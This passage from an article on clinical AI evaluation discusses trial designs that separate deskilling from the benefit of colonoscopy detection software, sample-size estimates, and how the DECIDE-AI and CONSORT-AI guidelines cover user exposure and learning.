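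ROLARR's analysis does not carry over completely, because experience with the robot made no clear difference to keyhole surgery. An AI tool may change how clinicians work without it. A trial therefore needs some clinicians who have never used the tool, and some cases in which regular users work without it. Imagine a trial that gives the tool to half of its hospitals at the start and to the rest two years later. At the hospitals with the tool, the software stays off for a random tenth of patients. The results after two years might be:

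| | ADR before the trial | ADR after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with the tool, software on | – | 33% |
| Hospitals with the tool, software off | 30% | 27% |
| Hospitals still waiting for the tool | 30% | 29% |

Adopting the tool would raise a hospital's rate by 4 percentage points (from 29% to 33%), while a hospital that already uses it would lose 6 points by switching it off (from 33% to 27%). The 2-point difference between the unaided rates is an estimate of deskilling, which a trial using only hospitals with the tool could not have separated from the tool's benefit.

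To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unaided ADR from 30% to 27%, researchers would need about 3,500 unaided colonoscopies before the trial and another 3,500 at the end. Allowing for the grouping of patients by doctor would raise both numbers. If the software is off in one case in ten, reaching 3,500 at the end would take about 35,000 colonoscopies at the hospitals with the tool. Regular unaided practice may preserve skills that doctors would lose if the software were always on, so the trial could underestimate deskilling in hospitals that never switch it off.

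The hospitals that wait must also stay unexposed, but staff move between hospitals and may have used a similar tool elsewhere. After two years, the waiting hospitals get the tool and the comparison with unexposed hospitals ends. Researchers can still follow every clinician through the logs and routine records, which costs little compared with the trial itself. Doctors at the first hospitals will have two more years of exposure than those at the others, so comparing the two groups would show whether the effect is still changing.

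### What reporting guidelines require

DECIDE-AI, the guideline for early live evaluations, has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Several concern exposure. Researchers should report

- how they familiarised users with the system, including any training before the study;
- how much exposure users had and how many times they used the system;
- any changes to the system during the study, when they happened and whether results changed afterwards;
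- how often users agreed with the system or changed their minds because of it;
- their evaluation of users' learning curves.

Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, 2025) used this list to check 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. On average, the studies met 85% of the general items but only 30% of those specific to AI. None reported how users were trained, how much exposure they had or how they learned.

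The review shows that the glaucoma literature contained almost no information about learning, but it can't show how well researchers report learning when they do study users. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues counted a study as a live evaluation if its patients had given informed consent, whether or not a clinician used the software to care for them. Some of the titles describe comparisons between algorithms, so those studies may have had no users to train. Nine of the 19 studies were also published before the guideline, and none cited it.

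The corresponding guideline for randomised trials, CONSORT-AI, covers how people interact with the AI, the skills users need and the analysis of errors, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*. However, users with the same skills can differ in their exposure to the AI. Two trials could both require endoscopists with ten years' experience, even if those in one had never seen the software and those in the other had used it a thousand times. Dividing the number of procedures by the number of doctors, as with the EndoMind trial, gives only an average, which could hide that one doctor did five cases and another did a hundred. A table of each clinician's number of cases before and during the trial would show these differences in half a page.
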